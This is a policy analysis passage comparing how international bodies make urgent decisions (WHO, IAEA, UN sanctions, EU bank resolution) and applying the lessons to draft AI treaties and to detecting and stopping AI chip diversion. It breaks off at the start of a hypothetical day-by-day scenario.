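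The draft measures AI training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires states to report runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ before they start. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility the agency monitors.

Normally the Director-General proposes changes to such technical rules and the Council votes on them. But if "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

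Ordinary progress in AI hardly requires such speed. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, or about 9% a month, so a fixed limit would not weaken much while the Council deliberated. A breakthrough could weaken it much faster. They also estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. After a discovery like that, the old limit might permit training that the treaty was meant to prevent.

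### How to count a majority

The Council first tries to reach consensus on a change. If it has not done so after 24 hours, it votes, and the change stands if a majority of the members "present and voting" accept it. The draft does not define that phrase, which in the UN General Assembly excludes members who abstain.

The rule for challenge inspections is less clear. Article III requires "a majority", while Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight of the 15 members. The Council can meet with only ten members present, so six votes could be enough under Article III but not under Article X.

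| For | Against | Abstain | Absent | Majority of votes cast | Majority of those present | Majority of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 5 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

If abstentions do not count as votes and seven of the ten members present abstain, a two-to-one vote would be enough to extend a worldwide limit indefinitely.

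The draft also does not specify when the 24 hours begin or when the Council must take up an urgent change, so members might not vote on it until day 29. If they reject a change on day three, it is unclear whether it ends at once or stays in force for the full period, because Article III provides that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days". Nothing prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. On Sarooshi's reading of *Meroni*, the Council would need the power to end or amend the change at any time.

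The drafters took the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless enough council members vote to stop it, which would take 12 votes in a council of 15. ISIA's Council must instead approve an inspection by majority. If that means eight of all 15 members, eight members could prevent an inspection by staying away or abstaining. A suspected state with a seat on the Council could vote on its own case.

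Once the Council approves an inspection, the process is faster than the chemical weapons procedure. The state must give access within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, so a government could stall unless it had already agreed to a list of names. The agency can carry out at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, although the Council can change that limit by majority vote.

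### Could the agency stop a shipment?

The Director-General can use the urgent power to change a definition, but not to halt a shipment. A new definition can still burden an importing state. If the Director-General halved the cluster limit to eight H100s, a university with 12 would have to move them to a monitored facility. The draft gives states 120 days to move their clusters when the treaty enters into force, but no transition period for later changes.

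Articles V and VI control shipments through ordinary rules. A state must notify the agency at least 14 days before AI chips move, within a country or across a border, and must give the agency the chance to observe. The agency must also authorise every sale or transfer.

| What is moving | Agency's starting point |
|---|---|
| AI chips to a member state | Presumption of approval |
| Chipmaking equipment to a member state | No presumption; the agency assesses the risk of diversion or of the recipient leaving the treaty |
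| Either one to a non-member | Presumption of denial |

The agency could therefore stop a suspicious shipment by refusing to authorise it, and two weeks' notice would often leave enough time. However, the draft does not settle whether the secretariat or the Council decides, or what evidence overturns the presumption of approval. It also sets no deadline for the agency's decision and gives chip importers no right of appeal. States get better terms for training runs, which can go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days of a report. The agency can extend that period, but the state can appeal to the Director-General or the Council against excessive delay.

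The only emergency clause on transfers gives power to states instead. They can move chips at once for safety or security reasons, and the agency verifies the move afterwards. A government could try to use this clause to hide a diversion.

The agency can also act on chips that have already arrived. It can require owners to switch them off when it cannot verify that nobody is using them for banned training, and it can pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities. These powers would cover computing rented out over the internet, which a ban on shipments does not. But the 30-day limit applies only to rule changes, and a pause lasts until the agency considers the run safe.

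The notice rule would have partly addressed Singapore's complaint in the Megaspeed case that it could not see what happened to servers after they left for Malaysia. Both governments would have had to coordinate with the agency on the chips' route and receipt. Malaysia would then have had to register the larger clusters and update the register every 90 days. But the registers go to the agency, so Singapore would still have had to ask the agency where the servers were.

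The draft does not oblige a supplier state to sell. The presumption of approval binds the agency, but the United States could still refuse an export licence under its own law. An importing state would therefore need two permissions instead of one.

Importing states would have some influence over the Council through the ten elected seats. Eight elected members voting together could block the extension of an urgent change even if all five permanent members supported it. The Conference cannot reverse the Council's decisions. States outside the Council would need to know about an urgent change to comply with it, but the draft does not specify how or when anyone must tell them.

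Any member can also block an amendment to the treaty. If the Council recommends an amendment, it takes effect unless a state rejects it within 90 days, so a state that misses the deadline has in effect consented. A single member cannot block changes to definitions and methods, which the Council can make by majority vote.

### A council of two

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published another draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which also appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. It keeps most of the earlier limits but replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the agreement would allow.

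The coalition's Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body below it tracks chips, coordinates checks on their use and maintains the technical rules. The coalition has no organ in which all members sit. The Council can invite states of its choice to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but those states have no vote.

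Scher and colleagues argue that this design reflects geopolitical reality and that the coalition can adapt faster if fewer parties have to agree. They expect the Council to grow and mention states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development as possible members. That description fits a supplier state such as the Netherlands better than it fits most importing states, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

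MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that the technical body's Director-General could make emergency changes to key thresholds for up to 30 days. Keeping a change for longer would require the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. Either government can veto the technical body's decisions, so either could probably end a change sooner. An urgent limit that one of them opposes would therefore last at most 30 days, however many other members supported it.

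The technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, again with 14 days' notice and a presumption of approval between members. Combined with the same veto, this rule would apparently let China block a delivery of Nvidia chips to Malaysia, or the United States block a delivery of Huawei chips to Brazil. The agreement does not require the vetoing government to give reasons or present evidence of diversion. A transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the consent of both governments from the start.

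The two governments would also have a say over work inside other countries. A training run of more than 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can complete in about a week, would need approval from on-site US and Chinese inspectors. A university in Thailand could therefore need both countries' permission for a fairly modest experiment. The agreement also allows for chips that the Council could disable remotely if nobody could verify how their owners were using them.

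A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so only the United States and China can refuse one on their own territory. The same problem affects complaints. Any member can question another's conduct, and the other must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain its conduct within five days. But the Council decides whether there was a violation, and a complaint against the United States or China could succeed only if the accused government agreed.

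| | ISIA draft | US–China coalition |
|---|---|---|
| What can an importing state learn? | Compliance matters that the Council reports to the Conference, and evidence that a declared training run broke the treaty | What the Council chooses to share; the United States and China receive all the technical body's information |
| What can it delay? | An amendment, by objecting; not an urgent change | Neither |
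| What can it reverse? | Nothing alone, but elected Council members can let an urgent change lapse | Nothing; it can recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore |

Amendments to the coalition's agreement take effect once the Council's members agree, even for states that object. Those states can leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time they must hand over or disable their larger chip clusters. The ISIA draft has the same condition. Leaving would be very expensive for a country that had built its data centres under either treaty.

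States would join mainly for access to chips, because non-members face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits and, if incentives fail, economic sanctions. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less, in their view, than the present course. An importing state has a more basic objection, which is that two other governments could rewrite the rules without it.

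MIRI expects that governments would adopt the agreement in stages. In its outline, the United States and China begin with joint commitments and limited information exchanges, then set up secure channels between officials and negotiate limits on training. Other countries join once the two have a firm agreement. Importing states that wait until then would probably find the voting rules already settled.

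### Force before a vote

Individual member states have the fastest power in both drafts. Under Article XII, a state with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to, may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chip clusters or bomb a data centre. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. No organ has to approve the action beforehand, so a state could seize a shipment of chips at sea on the day it received the intelligence. It would need evidence that the chips were meant for a superintelligence project, not just that they had been diverted.

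The acting state must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat ends. The other members agree in advance not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. ISIA's Council could condemn an unjustified attack by majority vote and would have to report to the Conference. In the coalition, the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

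MIRI argues that states have always acted against threats to their security, with or without a treaty, and that the agreement would give them alternatives to war. It cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful military action. The precedent is weak because Chapter VII leaves the decision to the Security Council. A state acting alone has only the right of self-defence in Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments think this covers an imminent attack, but training a model or shipping chips is very different from one. Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties, and members of an AI treaty cannot waive the rights of a country that never joined.

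### Shorter proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a ban on AI development above a set amount of computing. States would prepare and test emergency response plans, but would negotiate separately over an international agency to enforce the treaty. Until that agency existed, national governments would presumably handle urgent enforcement.

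In 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. Technical experts would make this urgent decision, and a country without an institute in the network might have no part in it.

Not all recent drafts are meant to restrict AI development. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English treaty for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The author describes the note as a work in progress.

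Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement deals most directly with imports. An international AI agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. If the agency could withdraw a certificate in an emergency, it could stop a whole country's imports of these chips because of one company's conduct. Importing states would need to know who could withdraw a certificate, on how much notice, and whether shipments would continue during an appeal.

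## What made these bodies fast or slow, and what kept them in check

EU officials sold Banco Popular in one night, whereas the IAEA's Board of Governors took more than three years to find Iran in non-compliance after an exile group revealed the country's hidden nuclear plants. Small organs took both decisions, so size explains little of the difference. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General alone can declare a global health emergency, but in 2014 it still took 138 days to declare one over Ebola in West Africa.

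The table compares the procedures. The last row describes a draft treaty that no state has adopted.

| Case | Who starts | Who decides | Vote to act or to stop | Deadline | Who is told | When the measure ends | Delay in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade blacklist | A US department | Committee of four or five departments | Majority to list | No effective deadline | The public, as it takes effect | When the committee agrees unanimously | 17 months from inspection to listing (Megaspeed) |
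| UN sanctions | A Security Council member | The Council's 15 members | Nine for and no veto | None | All UN members | On a set date, if there is one, or by a new vote | 4 days (Iraq, 1990) |
| Iran snapback | A state in the nuclear deal | The same Council | Nine for continued relief and no veto, to stop it | 30 days | The Council | By a new vote, open to veto | 30 days (2025) |
| Nuclear non-compliance | Inspectors, through the Director General | IAEA Board, 35 members | Majority of votes cast | None | All members and the UN | No set date | 51 days (North Korea), over 3 years (Iran) |
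| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state | Goes ahead without approval | 31 of 41 to stop it | 12 hours | The Council and the suspected state | 84 hours after access, unless extended | No known use |
| IMF emergency loan | The borrower and the Managing Director | Executive Board | Majority of votes cast | Vote possible 48–72 hours after the documents arrive | The Board, at once | Under the loan's own terms | 13 days (South Korea), 16 days (Greece) |
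| EU bank resolution | European Central Bank | Single Resolution Board, then the Commission | 14 of 27 governments can stop it, if the Commission asks them | 24 hours | The Commission, then the public | Permanent | One night (Banco Popular) |
| WHO health emergency | Director-General | Director-General | No vote | None | All member states | Recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed | 138 days (2014), 2 days (2026) |
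| ISIA draft (proposed) | Director-General | Director-General, then a council of 15 | Majority to keep the change | 30 days | Not specified | After 30 days, unless the council approves it | None, as no such treaty exists |

### Why the delays are hard to compare

These durations are measured from different starting points. The 17 months for Megaspeed are counted from a US inspection, and the figure would be higher if counted from the start of the investigation in 2024. The one night for Banco Popular excludes the years in which the bank lost money on property loans.

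The decisions also differ in force. UN sanctions and EU bank resolutions bind governments, while the WHO only gives advice. A finding by the IAEA's Board carries formal weight but does not force a state to admit inspectors.

Courts can also keep these bodies in check. An overnight bank sale is easier to defend when judges can review it later and award damages. By contrast, a state cannot even go to arbitration if the IAEA's Board reports it for failing to let the agency verify nuclear material.

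Money can compensate a shareholder, but an inspector's knowledge of a military secret can't be reversed. The harm from halting a chip shipment is partly reversible, because the seller can still deliver the chips later but can't restore the time the buyer lost.

These bodies differ most in how much they depend on powerful states. The Security Council used the same procedure over Kuwait in 1990, when it acted quickly, and over Ukraine in 2022, when Russia's veto blocked it. A quick decision may therefore reflect agreement among a few governments more than a well-designed procedure.

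### Who could stop a decision or undo it

The plenary seldom kept these bodies in check, because at the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW it cannot stop or reverse the urgent decisions compared here. Other restraints, such as the court judgment in the Kadi case and the vetoes that ended the Iran expert panel, had more effect. The IMF's evaluators also exposed how the Fund had handled the Greek loan, but only six years later.

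Importing states could not easily copy most of these checks. Refusing to cooperate works best for a state that others need, and very few states have a veto. Courts and expiry dates are more useful to a small state if the treaty creates them at the start.

### Recognising, deciding and carrying out

*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024), a paper from Maastricht University, proposes timing a response in three stages: recognising the crisis, deciding on measures, and carrying them out. The framework also considers how precise and binding the measures are, because a vague appeal is quicker to agree on than a detailed order. The paper applies the framework to the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

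That outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013, and the WHO received official notice on 23 March 2014. Its teams reached Guinea quickly, but its officials underestimated the outbreak. Limn's *Ebola's Ecologies* reports that Bruno Jochum of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called it exceptional because it had spread to several places, including a large city. A WHO spokesman called it "relatively small".

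An independent panel later found that the WHO took until August or September to recognise what would bring Ebola under control, according to Medical Xpress (2015). The Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, when there were already 1,779 confirmed and suspected cases.

Carrying out the response took longer still. Donors had pledged $2.89 billion by the end of 2014 but paid only $1.09 billion, or 38% (Centre for Public Impact). The United States sent its military to fill gaps, but its hospitals opened only after the epidemic had peaked (Grunewald, Leon and Greenwood 2017). By February 2016 there had been more than 28,000 cases and over 11,000 deaths (Busby, Grépin and Youde, *Ebola*, 2016).

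Delays in the other cases came at different stages. Most of the delay over Megaspeed seems to have come at the decision stage, as did the delay over Iran between 2003 and 2006. Since June 2025 the main problem with Iran has been getting the IAEA Board's demands carried out. Banco Popular's sale was quick at every stage because the supervision and the duty to carry out the sale were already in place.

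Voting rules and deadlines mostly shorten the decision stage. The 12-hour rule for chemical weapons inspections doesn't help a government detect a hidden weapons programme, and it doesn't shorten the inspectors' wait for access. A chip council with an equally strict deadline would still depend on customs officers, exporters and data centre operators to notice that chips were missing.

### Why one official could still be late

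The Director-General's power to declare an emergency comes from the International Health Regulations, which the WHO's members revised in 2005. Under Article 12, the Director-General first consults the affected state. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a panel of experts, for its views and then makes a decision that neither the state nor the committee can veto.

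A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations on matters such as surveillance and travel. They are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed. Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, notes that people in other fields envied these powers, but that the WHO lacks the money and means of enforcement to be as strong as many would like.

Senior WHO officials hesitated to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014 partly because they needed the affected governments. In June Keiji Fukuda, an assistant director-general, warned in an internal note that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act" and might damage cooperation. His colleague Sylvie Briand wrote that it would not help fight the epidemic at that stage. The WHO had by then known about the outbreak for more than two months, so they were weighing the consequences of a declaration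 as well as the medical facts.

Their concern had some basis, because other countries may respond to an emergency by restricting travel and trade more than the WHO recommends, which punishes a government for reporting a disease. But waiting also did harm, and the panel called the delay "significant and unjustifiable", according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ.

The panel also blamed unreliable reports of how the disease was spreading, poor information flow inside the WHO and difficult negotiations with countries. Letting one person decide alone would not remove any of these problems. An official who depends on a government for information may be as reluctant to offend it as a council would be.

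The WHO's rules let it declare a full emergency or none, with no step in between. Reviewers later suggested adding a lower level of alert to draw attention earlier. The IAEA's Board faced a similar all-or-nothing choice over Iran in 2003. In both cases, the lack of an intermediate step made it harder to take a decision with heavy consequences.

The WHO's earlier experience may have added to its caution. Abeysinghe contrasts the Ebola delay with the swift declaration over H1N1, or swine flu, in 2009. Critics had attacked the WHO for its handling of swine flu, so officials knew that a declaration could damage the organisation. This suggests that oversight after the event can slow later decisions, because officials have a reason to wait if critics punish false alarms more severely than missed emergencies.

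### A faster declaration in 2026

On 17 May 2026 the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, two days after Africa's continental health agency announced the outbreak. Native News Online reports that this was the first time the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had declared an emergency before convening an Emergency Committee. TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026) reports that he consulted both governments beforehand and promised to convene the committee urgently.

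The WHO acted when it knew of about 250 confirmed and suspected cases, compared with 1,779 in 2014. It decided much faster this time, but the outbreak had again been recognized late. Nobody knew how long the virus had been spreading. Eight days after the WHO acted, Tedros said that emergency teams were "playing catch-up" (Think Global Health, 2026).

By 17 November there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026). The strain had no approved vaccine or specific treatment and the area remained insecure, so these figures do not show that the early declaration was useless. The outbreak could have been worse with a later one.

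Uganda controlled its part of the outbreak and had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The same declaration covered both countries, which suggests that local conditions mattered more than the declaration's timing. Uganda also had an easier task because it started with only two confirmed cases. The WHO updated its recommendations again in late November, after a third committee meeting.

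### Voting rules and personal ties

A comparison of 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011 covered tens of thousands of decisions by their main decision-making bodies. In the long run, the bodies' annual output grew more where majorities could outvote individual states, probably because no single government could block a decision.

Delegating authority to an independent body, such as a secretariat, had no comparable effect on its own. It raised output only where the organisation also gave charities, companies, scientific experts and other outsiders more access to its work.

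But output counts decisions without measuring how long they took. The embargo on Iraq would count as one decision whether the Security Council took four days or four years to agree on it. The measure also leaves out decisions that an executive head takes alone, so delegation could make an organisation faster while lowering its measured output. The IAEA's Board did not act quickly on Iran despite majority voting.

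Heidi Hardt measured speed more directly in her book *Time to React*. She interviewed 50 ambassadors at the African Union, the European Union, the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe and the Organization of American States. She also collected data on 61 peace operations between 1991 and 2009. For response time, she counted from when the host government or the UN called for an intervention to when the operation started on the ground.

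The African Union was the fastest of the four, averaging 3.8 months, and the much richer European Union was the slowest, averaging six. Hardt attributes the difference to informal habits and personal relations. African Union ambassadors had more room to bargain in corridors and over dinner, and they trusted one another more. Their EU counterparts spent more of their time in formal meetings.

In one of her examples, Serbia threatened to end a European mission in Kosovo after Kosovo declared independence in 2008. Serbia's ambassador had become friends with other female ambassadors at a regular lunch. She argued with her government for the mission to continue, and Serbia changed its position.

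The Global Observatory's review, *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times*, finds the book's conclusions more persuasive than its methods. Hardt did not control for differences between the operations, though governments probably hesitate longer over a large military force than over a few civilian advisers. The review also questions whether a faster response is better if soldiers arrive without rifles. Because Hardt compared only four organisations, many other differences between them could produce the same ranking.

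Informal bargaining also disadvantages the states excluded from it, as the IMF's directors from outside the euro area found over Greece. If a chip council settled its cases in private talks, importing states without a seat would have no record to question.

### When emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen argued in 2019 that emergency powers in international organisations tend to become permanent. His later summary of his book for E-International Relations also discusses why some of them shrink again. He thinks the outcome depends on whether supporters or opponents of a power are more persuasive about whether it is proportionate. Supporters have to show that the danger is still serious and that the power works. Opponents do best when they can point to severe harm, especially the loss of widely accepted individual rights.

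His main comparison involves two powers the Security Council assumed after the attacks of September 2001. It began to impose general, permanent laws on all states, and sanctioned terrorism suspects without giving them a legal remedy. Most of the permanent members, including the United States, wanted to keep both powers.

The UN Security Council kept its lawmaking power and used it again in 2004 to stop terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction. Fear of terrorism was still high and the new duties fell on governments, so the objections convinced few states that did not already share them. The dispute over the blacklist peaked between 2006 and 2012, when that fear had receded and critics could describe people punished without a hearing, and the Council then gave way. The same powerful states had backed both the lawmaking and the blacklist, so their influence alone cannot explain the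 different results.

His other two examples come from the WHO. During the 2002–03 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, it issued travel warnings without prior authority, and its members then wrote many of the new powers into the 2005 regulations. But after swine flu, the backlash led to restrictions on its authority.

The IMF's exemption for Greece fits this account fairly well, since the Fund dropped it once its own staff doubted that it worked. But pressure from the US Congress explains the repeal at least as well.

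The embargo on Iraq fits Kreuder-Sonnen's theory less easily, because the reverse veto kept it in place for years after several permanent members had turned against it. It is not a direct counterexample, since the theory concerns new powers and the embargo used one already in the Charter. But it does suggest that winning the argument is of little use to opponents if the voting rule protects the measure. An expiry date helps them because supporters must then persuade others to renew it.

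Kreuder-Sonnen adds that international bodies generally have no proper emergency constitution, so their emergency measures tend to be informal and secretive. The IMF's Article XXVII is a partial exception. But written emergency rules restrain an organisation only if it has no easier way to get the same result, and the Fund did not need Article XXVII to create the exemption for Greece.

### What rapid expertise leaves out

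Urgent decisions rely on expert advice, and producing that advice quickly changes it. *Time frames* (Eijking 2026) examines the procedures that the WHO and the UN's World Food Programme use to produce rapid assessments.

WHO staff use algorithms to search news and other open sources, check what they find with local offices and health authorities, and rate the risk as low, moderate, high or very high. They can then discard the event, submit it for an internal emergency grading, or refer it directly to the Director-General as a possible global emergency. Once the WHO has graded an event as an emergency and approved a request for money, it can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours.

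The World Food Programme uses drones to survey damage after disasters. It says its software for analysing the images has cut assessment times from weeks to hours. Eijking warns that this makes the agency dependent on the technology's suppliers, whose goals may differ from its own.

He identifies three changes that together weaken the checks on overconfidence. Authority moves from specialists who know a place or a disease to the staff who coordinate the data. A single rating leaves little room for disagreement. Organisations tend to choose experts from their own networks, so outsiders have less chance to challenge them.

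Eijking bases this mainly on the organisations' own documents and does not test whether rapid assessments are less accurate. He also calls part of his argument speculative. The IMF's loan to Greece still illustrates the problem, because the directors who had to vote were given compromise wording from the staff that hid much of the disagreement among senior officials.

Other advisers passed on more of the uncertainty. Deloitte gave a wide range of values for Banco Popular, and Hans Blix showed the IAEA's Board satellite images so that it could judge some of the evidence on North Korea for itself.

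Heath proposes "forced dissent" as one remedy for the tension between expert advice and political decisions. For a chip council, this could mean requiring any request to stop a shipment to include a page with the strongest evidence against diversion. Staff could write that page in the same few hours as the rest of the file, and an importing state would have specific evidence to check against its own customs records.

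## A procedure for chip diversion with oversight by importing states

No international council has the power to delay a delivery of AI chips, so the procedure described here is hypothetical. Under it, one official can stop further deliveries to a suspected diverter, but the stop ends after ten days unless a council of 24 states confirms it. The consignment, council, probabilities and costs are invented, though the example draws on real smuggling cases, location checks and drug-control notices.

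### How quickly diverted chips disappear

Large diversions can take months. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. If the chips were sent at an even rate, an authority that noticed after one month and stopped deliveries two weeks later would have blocked about three quarters of them.

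A single batch can be in use much sooner. Air freight takes days, and Nvidia says Elon Musk's xAI began training on its first large cluster in Memphis in 2024, 19 days after the first rack arrived. Few smugglers could match that, but a chip authority should expect only weeks between delivery and first use. If it based its detection goals on that interval, as the IAEA does with conversion times, it would aim to detect a diverted batch and stop the next one within two or three weeks, far less than the 17 months the Megaspeed listing took.

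Some of the best evidence comes far too late for that.

| Signal | When it can appear | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tracker | In transit | Whether someone has found and moved it |
| Customs and trade records | Days to months after shipment | Whether an odd entry is fraud or a mistake |
| Location check | Once the chip is running and online | Who is using the chip |
| Exposed monitoring data | Once the server is running | Where the server really is |
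| Traces in a published AI model | After training and release | Where the chips were, and whether their use was lawful |

US authorities have hidden trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, according to a Reuters report relayed in TechRepublic's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips Diverted*. Trackers detect diversion early, but only while smugglers do not know which crates to search.

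Trade records can give grounds to suspect diversion without proving it. The US nonprofit C4ADS found high-value chip shipments with suspiciously round prices and no declared weight, freight or insurance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

Other signals depend on operators being careless. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, through monitoring software that the chips' operators had left open to the internet. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) notes Lava's caution that traffic could pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere.

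The researcher Will Depue looked at finished models instead. Training starts from pseudorandom numbers whose arrangement depends on the chip, and traces of them can survive in the published model. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that he found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, and that his method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But the companies could have rented those chips abroad, which was generally lawful until November 2026. By the time a model is public, it is also too late to stop the chips from being delivered.

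### What location checks can and cannot show

CSET's researchers compared inspections in person, by mail and by video with inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently qualify, Feldgoise told Tavenner. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The researchers would still use inspectors to follow up an alarm.

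In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own cryptographic key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A prompt reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has copied its key, while a late one may only mean that the network is busy. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours this method over satellite positioning because it is harder to fake.

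CSET puts the current accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are closer together than that, so a check might miss a server moved from one to the other, but it should easily distinguish Malaysia from mainland China. A chip that is in a crate or switched off cannot reply, and a missing reply could mean diversion, a construction delay or a broken cable.

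Researchers also differ on whether today's chips are secure enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add the check by updating firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible within two to four years, but warns that chips such as the H100 are probably not protected well enough against someone reinstalling older firmware. If so, a smuggler could remove the check by restoring the old version.

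In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia announced its own requirement that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will add physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The company gave no start date.

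Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software sends data from the customer's servers to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the location information is for US government audits. An importing state would presumably have to ask its data centres or the US government for data about chips on its own soil.

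Even perfect location data would not reveal who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips abroad supply two fifths of China's AI computing. A council that relied only on location checks would miss all of this rented computing, so it would also need operators' customer records.

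### Notices before export under the 1988 drug convention

The 1988 UN drug trafficking convention already lets importing states get advance notice of shipments of precursors, which are chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Many precursors also have lawful uses. If an importing state requests notice under Article 12(10)(a), exporting states must tell it before a shipment leaves who is sending what to whom, how much, and when. The importing state's officials can then check whether the order is genuine, object to it, or stop it. The convention does not require the importing state's consent, so a shipment can go ahead if that state does not reply.

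The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body of 13 members, has run an online system for these notices since 2006. By November 2024, 122 governments had formally asked to receive them, and 145 countries regularly used the system. It covered more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, according to *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026). That March, it helped authorities stop three tons of a chemical that could have made between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of fentanyl.

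The system also fails in ways that a chip regime would probably repeat. Recipients have not opened about 15% of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, according to slides from INCB. Reading a notice doesn't always prevent diversion either. The Board's 2024 precursor report describes the suspected diversion of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which can be turned into methamphetamine, on their way from Europe to Africa, although the exporters had given notice of both.

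Exporting governments can compare an order with the importing country's estimate of its legitimate needs. But more than 45 countries and territories have estimates over ten years old, and others have set theirs far above what they import, which makes a suspicious order look normal. Traffickers also switch to chemicals outside the convention. Of the 147 substances that governments reported in incidents over one year, only 18 were under international control.

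A chip regime could make better estimates, because chips need electricity. Ten thousand of the most powerful current chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 20 megawatts. If a buyer orders that many for a building with a five-megawatt connection, the building can power only about a quarter of them, and officials should ask where the rest are going.

The regime would also need to exempt small orders, or every university would have to give notice when it bought a single server. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a draft US rule, withdrawn in March 2026, that would reportedly have set lighter conditions for purchases of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Smugglers could split their orders to stay under such a limit, so officials would have to add up purchases by related companies. Because chips last for years and buyers can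 resell them, the regime would also have to require a new notice before each further move.

### Ten thousand chips, day by day

Suppose a data centre company in an importing state orders 10,000 chips in four equal batches. Two weeks before the first batch leaves, the supplier state notifies the importing state and the secretariat. The importing state checks the company, the site and its power supply, and does not object. After the first two batches arrive, 1,500 of the 5,000 chips do not respond to a location check, although they should be running by then.

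| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretariat receives the alert. The third batch is due to leave on day 3 |
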